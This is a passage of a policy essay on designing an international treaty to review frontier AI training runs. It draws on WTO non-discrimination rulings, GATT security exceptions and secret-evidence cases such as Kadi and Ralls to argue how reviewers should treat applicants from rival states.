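Recusing State B's reviewers would also exclude the people with the strongest motive to find mistakes. State B's engineers might spot a way to steal the model that three neutral reviewers had missed, and that flaw would matter regardless of who found it. The treaty could let State B read a version of the file with trade secrets removed and submit written objections. The neutral reviewers would decide which objections deserved an answer, State A's developer would reply to those, and the final decision would address both the objections and the replies. State B could then influence the outcome only by convincing the neutral reviewers that its objections were correct.

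### Would a rival sign?

Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests. Recusal would remove the main attraction of the MIRI draft for the United States and China, which is the veto over each other's training runs. China would lose its vote on American runs, the ones it worries about most.

In exchange, the United States would lose its vote on Chinese runs. The value of this trade depends on which state is ahead. A state six months behind gains a lot from delaying its rival and loses less from being delayed, so it has more reason to want both states to keep their vetoes. States that are level, or that each expect to lead half the time, have more to gain from giving them up. The best time to agree on recusal would be before either state knows which will have the next big run ready, but states seldom time negotiations that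 way.

State B might accept having no vote if it could send an observer to the review, object in writing, and appeal against an approval. That would probably be enough if the training run threatened only the sales of State B's developer. It would not be enough if State B feared that the model would let State A disable State B's nuclear forces, because no government would let three engineers from neutral countries judge that risk.

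The United States and China seem less likely to accept full recusal than an arrangement like the ICJ's, with one reviewer from each country and enough neutral reviewers to outvote both. Each government would give up its veto but keep a reviewer on the panel. Even this would be acceptable only if both governments trusted the neutral reviewers enough, and several of those reviewers would probably come from countries that buy chips from one side and sell minerals to the other.

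## Equal treatment of applicants from different states

Even a reviewer from a neutral country may be more lenient toward the state that sells that country its chips. If the treaty requires equal treatment, a state whose applicant was refused can challenge this without proving the reviewer's motive. It has to show that the body treated a similar applicant from another state better, and that no relevant difference explains it. The main difficulty is deciding which applicants are similar and which differences are relevant, and trade lawyers have argued about both for decades.

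### Most-favoured-nation and national treatment

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, contains two rules of equal treatment. Article I requires most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which means a member that gives an advantage to a product from any country must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like products from every other member. Article III requires national treatment, which means a member may not treat imports worse than like domestic products.

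Suppose State B's reviewer approves a developer in State C that checks its transfer logs every 60 days. Most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment would require the reviewer to accept the same interval from State A's developer. National treatment would require the reviewer to accept from State A's developer whatever they would accept from State B's own developer. A reviewer who approves everybody except State A's developer breaks the MFN rule. But a treaty that contained only MFN treatment would not prevent protectionism, because a reviewer who approves State B's developer and refuses all foreign ones breaks only the national treatment rule.

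The GATT's national treatment rule would need a small change, because the international body would have no developers of its own. The treaty could require the body to treat applicants from each member state no less favourably than applicants from any other, including the reviewers' own states. National treatment in its usual form would matter more under the scheme of Trager and colleagues, in which states refuse imports from uncertified jurisdictions. It would stop State B from holding State A's regulator to a standard that State B's own regulator doesn't meet.

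Both rules should cover procedure as well as results. A body could favour an applicant by giving it an earlier place in the queue, a chance to correct its application or an extra week to answer questions, and a developer with 100,000 idle chips might value these advantages more than leniency on a technical point. However, both rules would still allow a body to refuse every applicant on flimsy grounds.

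### What has to be alike

The GATT compares products. Other trade rules, on testing, food safety and exceptions, make different comparisons, and a training treaty could use any of these comparisons.

| Rule | What a panel compares | Equivalent for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Articles I and III | Like products | Two models that would compete for the same customers |
| Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), Article 5.1.1 | Suppliers of like products "in a comparable situation" | Two developers whose compliance the body can check equally well |
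| SPS Agreement, Article 2.3 | Members where "identical or similar conditions prevail" | Two states with similar risks of theft or misuse |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.5 | The levels of protection a member chooses in different situations | The risk the body accepts from two different kinds of run |
| GATT Article XX, opening clause | "Countries where the same conditions prevail" | Two states, when the body defends unequal treatment on safety grounds |

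Article XX gives members a defence when they break the GATT's other rules for aims such as protecting health, but its opening clause forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions on trade.

The most useful ruling on likeness is the WTO Appellate Body's in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012). In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry but left menthol on sale. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia complained to the WTO, whose panel compared the two kinds from the perspective of young smokers because the law aimed to reduce smoking among the young. The Appellate Body agreed that the two were like products but rejected the panel's method. It held that likeness depends on how closely products compete, and that the regulator's purpose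 matters only where it affects that competition. Laws often have several purposes, so purpose is a poor guide to what a panel should compare. It was enough that young people starting to smoke would accept either kind, even if older smokers would not switch.

The definition of "alike" could decide State A's case. If two runs counted as alike only when they were equally safe, State A's developer would have to prove that its run was as safe as State C's without having seen State C's file. If they counted as alike whenever they used roughly the same amount of computation and the same broad kind of training, the developer could show that quickly. The approving body, which holds both files, would then have to explain why it had treated the two runs differently.

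The trade lawyer Robert Howse read the cigarette ruling in much this way, suggesting in IELP Blog's *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case* (2012) that once a complainant shows a lopsided effect on imports, the regulator has to show that a legitimate distinction caused it. A training treaty should expressly place this burden on the regulator. The legal scholar Du notes that the meaning of national treatment has long been uncertain, so copying the word "like" from the GATT would carry over that uncertainty. Market competition is also a poor test of likeness for a model that an army will keep for its own use.

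### Security records and the whole-country problem

Suppose developers in State A and State C each apply to train with 10^26 FLOP, under a treaty whose ceiling allows it. Their plans differ in some way, and the body approves only the one from State C.

If State C's data centre could withstand a skilled team of thieves and State A's could not, the body has a good reason to treat them differently. State A's general reputation for leaking secrets would be a weaker reason. The WTO considered a similar generalisation in *Russia – Railway Equipment* (2020). Russia required certificates for railway products, and its inspectors had to visit the factories every year to keep the certificates valid. Between April 2014 and August 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea and fighting had begun in eastern Ukraine, the Russian certifier suspended 14 certificates covering Ukrainian products. It later returned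 two applications without considering them. It said Ukraine was too dangerous for its inspectors. RFE/RL reported that the affected companies' exports to Russia fell from $1.7 billion in 2013 to $51 million in the first seven months of 2015. A war between the two countries would have cut sales anyway.

Article 5.1.1 of the TBT Agreement entitles foreign suppliers to have their products assessed on terms no less favourable than those for other suppliers "in a comparable situation". The panel decided that the Ukrainian suppliers were not in a comparable situation, because Russian inspectors faced danger in Ukraine that they did not face elsewhere. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding because the panel had relied on evidence about Ukraine in general. This evidence included a UN human rights report that described armed conflict in Crimea and the Donbas, but the suppliers were not in those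 areas. The Appellate Body said that a fact about a whole country can be relevant, but only if it affects the particular supplier. It also rejected the panel's view that Russia had a margin of discretion in balancing its inspectors' safety against the suppliers' interests, and said the panel should have established objectively whether the danger prevented inspections at those factories.

This was of limited help to Ukraine. The panel had made no findings about the danger in the suppliers' own regions, so the Appellate Body could not decide whether Russia had broken Article 5.1.1.

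A training treaty should adopt the supplier-by-supplier test. The body could then count a law that obliges every company in State A to give data to its intelligence service, since that affects every developer there, provided it also checked whether State C has such a law. It could also treat State A differently if State A refused to admit inspectors, because the body could not then check compliance. It could not refuse a careful developer on the grounds that a careless one in the same country had its model stolen. Disputes would still be possible, since the AI industry in most countries is small and a developer may share staff, suppliers and buildings with the company whose model was stolen.

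### Safety record, military links and published weights

A developer's safety record helps predict how safely it will operate in future, but records from different states may not be comparable. Suppose State A requires developers to publish every incident and State C does not. State A's developer might then report nine incidents while State C's reports two and does not disclose the rest. Comparing the totals would penalize State A's developer for being open, so the body should compare only incidents that both developers had to report, or ask each for a confidential list of the same kinds of incidents. A new company has no record to assess, so the body could ask it to complete a smaller training run first, provided it asks the same of new companies from every state.

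Rules on military links can also treat applicants unequally if they depend on legal form rather than substance. State A's army might buy access to a model under a published contract, while State C's army could requisition any model without one. A rule against defence contracts would count only against applicants from State A, although both armies could use the model. If the treaty counts military use as a risk, the body should ask whether an army could obtain the model, and on what terms.

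Publishing a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) increases the risk of misuse, because anyone who downloads them can try to train away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. The body can therefore treat State A's developer differently from State C's if only State A's plans to publish. But the extra danger arises on publication, perhaps months after training starts, so the body could let both developers train and require State A's to get permission before publishing. This would work only if the body could enforce the requirement, and a government that wanted the weights published might ignore it.

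### Neutral rules that burden one state

A rule can discriminate without mentioning nationality, which lawyers call de facto discrimination. The American ban on clove cigarettes was an example. It applied to every manufacturer, but it removed mainly Indonesian products from the market, while competing American products stayed on sale.

Unequal effects alone do not make a rule unlawful. According to ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, the TBT Agreement permits harm to imports if it stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States could not show such a distinction for banning clove cigarettes but exempting menthol. IELP Blog's *The Cloves AB Report* (2012) recounts that flavouring attracts young people by hiding the harshness of the smoke, and that menthol does this as well as clove does. The United States replied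 that a menthol ban might drive millions of addicted adults to the black market or to their doctors. The Appellate Body was not convinced, because nicotine causes the addiction and ordinary cigarettes would still be on sale. In a passage that Third World Network quotes, it stressed that the United States could ban clove cigarettes if it did so even-handedly. The menthol exemption made the ban unlawful. The United States kept its law and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

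In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body held that the United States had not calibrated its conditions for a "dolphin-safe" tuna label to the risks that different fishing methods posed to dolphins in different oceans. Mexico's fleet fished mainly in the eastern tropical Pacific, where tuna swim beneath dolphins, and often set its nets around the dolphins, so most of its tuna could not carry the label. The United States had good reason to worry about that method. But other methods also kill dolphins in other oceans, and there American law generally did not require anyone to certify that the catch had killed or seriously injured none. The United States changed the rules in 2013, but the Appellate Body found them still discriminatory in 2015. It accepted a later version in December 2018, ten years after Mexico first complained.

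Three plausible criteria for training runs show how these tests might apply.

A rule that refused approval to any developer more than 25 per cent owned by a government would fall mainly on countries that finance AI through state companies and public funds. The rule has a respectable purpose, because a government that owns a developer and also appoints its regulator may be tempted to hide an accident. But a government can also pressure a private company to hide one, through contracts, subsidies or the criminal law. The rule would be easier to defend if it required an independent regulator for every developer and closer checks wherever the government could overrule that regulator. A panel should also ask why the threshold is 25 per cent, especially if State B owns 24 per cent of its leading developer.

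Suppose the body accepts only chips with a particular tamper-proof monitor, and an American company makes all of them. Chinese developers could not comply if US export rules, which already prevent them from buying many advanced chips, kept them from buying these. The body needs a reliable count of the computation, which might be impossible with unmonitored chips. It could follow the approach in Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement, which is to regulate performance instead of design where appropriate. The body would specify how accurate and tamper-resistant the monitor must be, publish the test, and accept any manufacturer's chip that passed. If no Chinese chip passed a fair test, the unequal result would be justified.

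Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of their leading models, while most leading American developers keep theirs private. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception. A ban on training models whose weights will be published would therefore burden China more, but the difference in risk might justify it. That justification would weaken if the approval body let developers give copies of the weights to several hundred business customers, any of whom could remove the safeguards or lose the files. The exemption would resemble the one in the WTO case US – Clove Cigarettes, in which the United States banned clove cigarettes, mostly imported from Indonesia, but allowed menthol cigarettes, mostly made domestically.

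Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement, which deals with inconsistent levels of protection in different situations, could help when State A's runs have no close match. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), Australia had banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, yet admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. The Appellate Body found the difference in protection arbitrary even though the products were different. Similarly, State A's developers might train new models from scratch while State B's mostly improve old ones through reinforcement learning. If a thief would gain as much from either model, the approving body should have to explain why it demands stronger security from State A.

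### Three refusals out of five

State A might try to show discrimination from the body's overall record. If the body has refused three of State A's five applications and one of the ten from all other states, the refusal rates are 60 per cent and 10 per cent, which looks like strong evidence of discrimination.

To see how far chance could explain it, assume that the body refuses four of the 15 applications and that nationality plays no part in which four. There are 1,365 ways to choose them. In 100 of these, exactly three of the refusals fall on State A (ten ways to choose three of its five applications, times ten ways to choose the remaining refusal from the others). In five more, all four fall on State A. So the probability of a split at least this uneven is:

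(100 + 5) / 1,365 = 7.7%

Statisticians call this a one-sided exact test. State A would fail under the common convention that a result should have less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance. If the body had refused one more of State A's applications, making four of its five and one of the other ten, the probability would be 1.7 per cent and State A would succeed. If it had refused only two of the five, the probability would be 24 per cent. A panel should hesitate to let its decision depend on a single application.

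The calculation also overstates State A's case if other states are watching their own records. Suppose the 15 applications come from three states, five from each. If refusals fall at random, the probability that at least one state receives three or more of the four is 23 per cent, so bad luck alone would quite often lead a state to complain in good faith.

But a panel that insisted on the 5 per cent threshold would often miss real discrimination. If the body consistently tended to refuse 60 per cent of State A's applications and 10 per cent of the rest, a sample of five applications from State A and ten from other states would meet the threshold only about 44 per cent of the time. More data would help, since six refusals out of ten, against two out of 20, would occur by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time. But if five companies each attempted one or two frontier runs a year, the body would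 need three to six years to collect 30 applications, and State A would have lost its lead well before then.

All of these figures assume that the applications were equally good. If State A's developers wrote worse containment plans, three refusals out of five would be unremarkable, and the figures cannot show whether they did. The record is better used as grounds for examining the files. If State A could show a split as uneven as three in five against one in ten, the panel could order the body to disclose how it treated the closest comparable applications, with trade secrets removed, and to explain the differences.

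The panel would often learn more from individual findings than from final results. A review might assess 40 controls, so 15 reviews would yield 600 findings, although those within one file would not be independent. If the reviewers had called a 60-day log interval adequate in four files and inadequate only in State A's, the panel could ask about that specific difference.

### Exemptions for allies

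MFN treatment discourages states from favouring their allies. Suppose the body excuses State C, a close ally of State B, from on-site inspection. Under an unconditional rule, it would also have to excuse State A and every other member in a comparable situation. State B might then decide the favour was not worth granting.

If the body grants a bad exemption, equal treatment can spread it to other states. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and State C obtains permission to train a medical model with 10^26. State A and every other state with an equivalent project would then have a claim to the same permission. The treaty should let the body end the inequality either by extending State C's permission to others or by withdrawing it, as the United States could have complied in the cigarette case by banning menthol. Withdrawal is better for safety but would disappoint State A, which would win its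 case and still be unable to train. If State C had already finished its training run, withdrawal would not remedy the inequality.

The body could also write a rule that favours an ally without naming it. The European Union banned most seal products in 2009 but exempted those from traditional Inuit hunts. Virtually all of Greenland's products could qualify, while most of Canada's and Norway's could not. Greenland is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, an EU member. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body found a breach of MFN treatment. It accepted that the EU could act on public concern for seals, but the defence failed under the opening clause of Article XX, partly because the EU had not done as much to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption as it had for Greenlandic Inuit. Helping one applicant more than another can therefore be favouritism too. If the body's engineers spend a month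 coaching State C's developer through the safety standard, they should offer State A's developer the same.

A body could also quietly favour some states by giving them longer deadlines. The United States gave countries in the Caribbean region three years to adopt devices that let turtles escape from shrimp nets, but gave Asian countries four months. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body treated this difference as one sign of unjustifiable discrimination.

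Some exemptions should be conditional. If State C is exempt from on-site inspection because it let the body install monitors in all its data centres, State A should not get the same exemption without accepting monitors too. American diplomats once interpreted most-favoured-nation (MFN) clauses this way, according to the United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Under its 1778 treaty with France, if the United States granted a third country a trade privilege in return for a concession, France could have the privilege only by making the same concession. John Jay, who ran American foreign affairs, applied the same reasoning to the Dutch in 1787 because he thought it unjust that they should get for nothing what France had bought "at a great price". The United States switched to the unconditional form in 1923.

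Whether a state can receive an exemption for its training runs in return for a concession should depend on what it offers. Monitors in data centres reduce the risk that inspections are meant to control, so a state without them is not in a comparable situation to one that has them. A promise to buy State B's chips does not reduce any risk, and the body should not grant exemptions in return for it. The same reasoning could apply to a group of allies that recognise one another's safety reviews. The WTO's services agreement allows such arrangements for licences, but requires the participants to give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join. State A should get the same opportunity, with entry criteria that it could meet.

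Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would give special consideration to the American and Chinese governments' own verification efforts, so it does not start from equality between states. They also suggest attracting other countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. A strict most-favored-nation (MFN) clause would extend each such offer to every member, making it harder to win over a reluctant state with a special deal.

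### The dispute over the principle itself

A training treaty would be borrowing most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment while the United States wants to rewrite it. On December 15, 2025, the United States told other WTO members in USTR's *US WTO Reform Paper* that the principle belonged to a period when governments expected economies to converge on open markets. It argued that this expectation had been naive and that countries must now "be able to treat different trading partners differently". It also argued that the principle discourages deals, because two countries that lower tariffs for each other must usually lower them for all other WTO members.

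In March 2026 the United States argued that the most-favoured-nation (MFN) principle already had many exceptions. GATT Article XXIV lets members favour partners in a customs union or free trade area if the agreement covers substantially all their trade. The United States said many members had stopped observing this condition. A 1979 decision also lets rich countries give preferences to poor ones. The United States proposed exploring whether MFN treatment should depend on how open a country's markets are and on its commitment to fair competition and transparency.

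The exceptions are real, but widespread evasion of a rule can be a reason to enforce it. Kanth, who covers the talks for Third World Network, reports that many WTO members took that view over the summer. They blamed poor implementation and wanted to reaffirm the principle, while a small group of industrialised countries wanted to discuss whether it was still appropriate. A US senator also opposed the American position. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published three days after the December paper, the senator objected that the administration had not consulted Congress, which had written these principles into US law.

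The EU has taken a position between the American and Chinese ones. *US, EU, China set out rival visions* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the EU still regards MFN treatment as a cornerstone of predictable trade. But it wants to review whether the exceptions leave enough room for economic security, and to allow sector-specific agreements whose benefits go only to participants. China wants the principle to remain the bedrock of the WTO and says that 72 per cent of world goods trade still takes place on MFN terms. At a meeting in Geneva on October 12, its ambassador, Li Yongjie, said members could not follow the principle only when it suited them and should not use new exceptions to make it conditional. Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed the African Group, Pakistan, India and Indonesia among those who agreed that reform should uphold the principle.

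No side in the WTO reform talks is close to winning. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March produced no meaningful outcome on reform. One expert described the October progress reports as "soul destroying reading" in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said on November 30 that no area of negotiation had returned to substantive bargaining. Members are now aiming for results at their next ministerial conference, in 2028.

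Much of the American complaint concerns tariffs and would not apply to training runs. A state that cuts a tariff gives up some revenue and some protection for its own industry, so it has a reason to ask for something in return, whereas a body that approves a safe run gives up nothing it was entitled to keep. The claim that some countries' systems differ too much for equal treatment to be fair does apply, and State B could make it about almost any feature of State A. Under the test of a comparable situation, State B would at least have to say how that feature made this developer's run more dangerous.

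The United States and China might also switch positions on most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment. American developers would file many of the applications, so the United States would have good reason to want a rule that stopped reviewers from discriminating by country. China would then have to defend MFN treatment for American applicants.

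## Security exceptions and secret evidence

Equal treatment would require the body to identify a real difference between State A's run and the runs it had approved. State B could escape that requirement if the treaty contained a security exception, which would release it from its duties when its security was at stake. Such exceptions rarely apply in trade treaties, since most disputes about goods such as beef or cigarettes have nothing to do with security. But the body reviews training runs because a stolen or uncontrollable model could be a security disaster, so an exception in a training treaty would apply to nearly every case. State B could truthfully say that almost any refusal concerned security, even if its motive was political.

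If the treaty allowed each member to do whatever it considered necessary for its security, State A could also use that clause to start a training run that the body had refused, on the grounds that its army needed the model before State B's army got one. A general exception would therefore defeat the safety review as well as the safeguards against abuse of that review.

### GATT Article XXI

The best-tested clause of this kind is Article XXI of the GATT. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other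 emergency in international relations". Paragraph (c) covers duties under the UN Charter, such as sanctions.

For more than 70 years, no panel had to interpret the article, until Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia. In 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing directly from Ukraine into Russia. The cargo had to go through Belarus instead, and some goods could not cross Russia at all without special permission. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because only Russia could judge its own security needs. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel should not decide the matter.

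The panel in the WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia. It held that some questions were for the panel to decide and others were for the state invoking the exception.

| Question | Who decides | Answer in Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Yes, from 2014 |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes |
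| What essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | Russia said little, but enough |
| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only whether the link is implausible | The link was not implausible |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state | The panel left this to Russia |

The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, because the three headings would not limit states if each could decide whether it met them. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they raise military interests or threaten public order.

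The drafting history supported the same reading. The panel relied on Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's papers from 1947, when the United States proposed the wording. The War Department's representative wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself. His colleagues outvoted him, and one of them thought it better to abandon the charter than to give every country such an easy pretext.

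Good faith requires the state to describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. Russia gave hardly any detail. It put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over a border, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative cited a paragraph from one of Ukraine's own trade reports, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel thought this was enough because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that there was an armed conflict.

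The plausibility requirement is weaker still. A measure fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state adopted it to protect its security. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were an immediate response to that agreement, but thought the agreement was too closely connected to the conflict to treat separately. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a later study of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether they were plausible or in good faith. A court that asked about Russia's main purpose might well have ruled against Russia.

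Suppose that State A's developer applies during an emergency, when the navies of States A and B are facing each other across a strait. State B says it fears that State A's army will use the model, and a refusal would plausibly protect State B from that. The refusal would stand however good the containment evidence was, as would further refusals on the same ground until the crisis ended. In calmer times, State B could not use the clause at all, even to refuse a model that anybody could steal. The exception in Article XXI depends on relations between the two countries, which are very weak evidence of whether a training run is safe.

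### Piracy, steel and labels

The next case, *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020), arose from the same Gulf dispute that had closed four countries' airspace to Qatari aircraft. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was retransmitting football matches from the Qatari network beIN. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted the pirates. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a clause almost identical to Article XXI, and the panel applied the test from the Russian case to it.

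The panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency. Saudi Arabia wanted to end all dealings between Saudis and Qataris, and the panel found that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client plausibly served that aim, but that failing to prosecute the pirates did not. Saudi prosecutors could have charged beoutQ without dealing with Qatar, and beoutQ's piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. Saudi Arabia lost on that point, appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases, and settled with Qatar in 2022. The plausibility requirement can therefore defeat some security claims. If State B cited a naval crisis to stop a hospital in State A from training a model to read X-rays, a panel might find the connection just as implausible.

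The United States lost the next cases, in December 2022, at an earlier step. In 2018 it had put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, arguing that a global glut was weakening an industry that its armed forces needed. Four panel reports found that it had not acted in time of war or other emergency, according to Third World Network. In *US – Origin Marking* (2022), a WTO panel considered an American rule requiring goods made in Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The United States said it was responding to China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and of human rights there. The panel held that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity" (quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*).

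The steel reports deal with the situation closest to State A's. Much of the rivalry over AI concerns economic strength that might one day become military strength, and the United States made the same argument about steel. On the panels' reading, State B could not treat State A's growing lead as an emergency. But the United States lost because of the third heading in Article XXI(b), and it might have won under a clause without headings.

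### Who should judge

The United States has long held that the clause is self-judging: each state alone decides whether it applies. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022) bases this on the text, which says that "nothing" in the GATT prevents a member from taking "any action" that "it considers necessary". In March 2026 the United States asked other members to adopt this reading officially. Under this reading, a panel would no longer review a state's use of the exception and would report only that the state had invoked it.

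*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) sets out the American reasons, which are that a trade organisation is the wrong place to debate political matters and that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential to its security. Events since 2022 support the second reason. The United States rejected both December rulings, and in 2025 it raised the steel tariffs to 50 per cent.

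In return, the Biden administration proposed in December 2024 that a state harmed by a security measure should bring a non-violation claim, which seeks to rebalance trade benefits without accusing anyone of breaking the rules. In March 2026 it was unclear whether the Trump administration agreed.

*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, replies that state practice since 1949 does not support a fully self-judging clause, and that the United States is largely alone in reading it that way. That may be a little strong, since Russia made much the same argument in 2019 and the panel in that case found no common understanding among members. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that only a powerful state can call its trade policy a security matter and expect others to tolerate it, so the American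 reading would give powerful states an immunity that poorer ones could not use. A Dutch delegate had already pointed out in 1947 that, with several peace treaties still unsigned, his country could call the times an emergency and protect its farmers as much as it liked.

The argument from futility is weaker for training runs than for tariffs. Only the United States can lift an American tariff, but if State B's reviewer loses an appeal, the panel can approve the run itself or tell the body to approve it. State B has to act only if the chips need its signature.

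This suggests that State B should be able to judge for itself what it does at home, but not whether State A may train. Decisions at home would include whether to admit a particular inspector to its own data centres or let its ministries buy State A's model.

### What Kadi was told

Even without an exception, State B could say that its evidence is secret and ask the other reviewers to trust it. Article XXI(a) lets WTO members withhold such evidence, and *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has defined how this right affects review. Russia relied on it to avoid explaining itself further, and the panel could manage without the explanation because a war is hard to hide. That is less likely to work for a flaw in a data centre, which is much easier to hide.

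Judges have more experience with secret evidence in sanctions cases. On October 17, 2001, a UN Security Council committee, at the request of the United States, put the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, as the Council's resolutions required, and nobody told him why.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure freezing Kadi's assets, because the EU institutions had given him neither their reasons nor a hearing. It rejected the argument that judges may not review a measure that carries out a Security Council decision. The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, which the European Commission sent to Kadi. He responded, but the Commission kept his assets frozen.

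The second ruling, in the European Court of Justice's *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), is the more useful one for a training treaty, because the Court had to decide about evidence that neither it nor the Commission had ever seen. They had only a summary, which contained five allegations. One was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The Court found this too vague to count, since it named no firms, dates or extremists. The other four were specific enough to answer. One alleged that an attack on an American facility might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi was a major shareholder. He produced auditors' reports and said that the Saudi authorities would surely have questioned him if they had believed the allegation.

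The Commission had no evidence to rebut this, because the UN had sent it only the summary. The Court held that the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and that the accused person does not have to disprove them. It dismissed all the allegations. One of them, about a man Kadi had hired in 1992, might have justified freezing his money in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping it frozen in 2008.

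A lower court had required the Commission to disclose evidence it did not have, and the Court of Justice corrected that error. An authority may withhold secret evidence, but judges must ignore any allegation that the remaining evidence does not prove. A single proven reason would have been enough to keep Kadi on the list.

The Court also explained how judges should handle an authority's secret evidence. The authority need only show them enough to support its reasons, but it can't refuse their requests on the ground of secrecy. The judges decide for themselves whether keeping evidence from the person concerned is justified. If it isn't, and the authority still won't disclose the evidence, they disregard it. If secrecy is justified, they can have a summary sent to the person. They then assess how far the person's inability to answer the evidence makes it less reliable.

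The UN removed Kadi from its own list in 2012, before he won his case. EU governments complained that such rulings would force them to expose intelligence, according to FDD (2013), the website of an American think tank.

An international body that had only a one-page summary from State B would be in the same position as the Commission in *Kadi*. Under the rule from that case, it would have to ignore the summary once State A's developer had answered it in detail, unless State B produced something more.

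### The Ombudsperson

In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people asking to be removed from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, does independent research, interviews the petitioner and reports to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member opposes it or one member refers the case to the Security Council. The office had accepted 111 petitions by September 2024, but none in the preceding six months (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The committee removed another name after an Ombudsperson's report in June 2025.

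Before 2011, one member of the committee could keep a person on the list by withholding consent. After that, a member that wanted to overrule the Ombudsperson had to persuade all the others or refer the matter to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. A training treaty could also require every other member's agreement to overrule an independent reviewer, but not allow referral to a body where some states have vetoes.

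Kadi argued that the new Ombudsperson could not compel governments to hand over information and that petitioners still did not see the evidence against them. In 2013 the Court of Justice agreed that the UN procedure, even with the Ombudsperson, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. State A would have the same complaint about an independent reviewer who could read only what State B chose to supply.

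### Ralls and the wind farms

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese managers of the engineering group Sany, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012. The sites overlapped restricted airspace and a bombing zone. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States ordered Ralls to stop work, and on September 28, 2012, President Obama gave the company 90 days to sell the projects. Ralls knew the government saw a threat to national security, but not what evidence it had.

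Ralls had met the committee and sent it documents, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that this was not enough, because the company could not answer concerns it did not know about. The government must tell a company in this position about the action against it, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to rebut that evidence, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The government did not have to disclose the classified evidence. In November 2014 it handed over 3,487 pages, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*.

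Ralls did not get its wind farms back, but a 2015 settlement let it sell them to a buyer it had chosen and the government had previously objected to, according to China Daily's *China's Sany settles lawsuit against US government* (2015). Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* says neither court showed any interest in second-guessing the security judgement. It also suggests that the government settled partly to stop a judge from ruling on whether the committee could issue orders without the president.

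Kadi and Ralls both won on procedure, but only Kadi's judges asked whether the allegations were true. Under a training treaty that copied *Ralls*, State A's developer would receive a large set of documents but would still be refused. The documents would help if the developer could fix the problem, just as a wind farm company might offer to move a turbine if it knew that was the one the navy was worried about.

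### State B's intelligence

Suppose State B's reviewer says an intelligence source has revealed a danger in State A's training run. There are four common ways to handle such a claim.

| Method | Who sees the evidence | What State A gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Only State B, or State B and the panel | An allegation it can answer | State B writes the summary |
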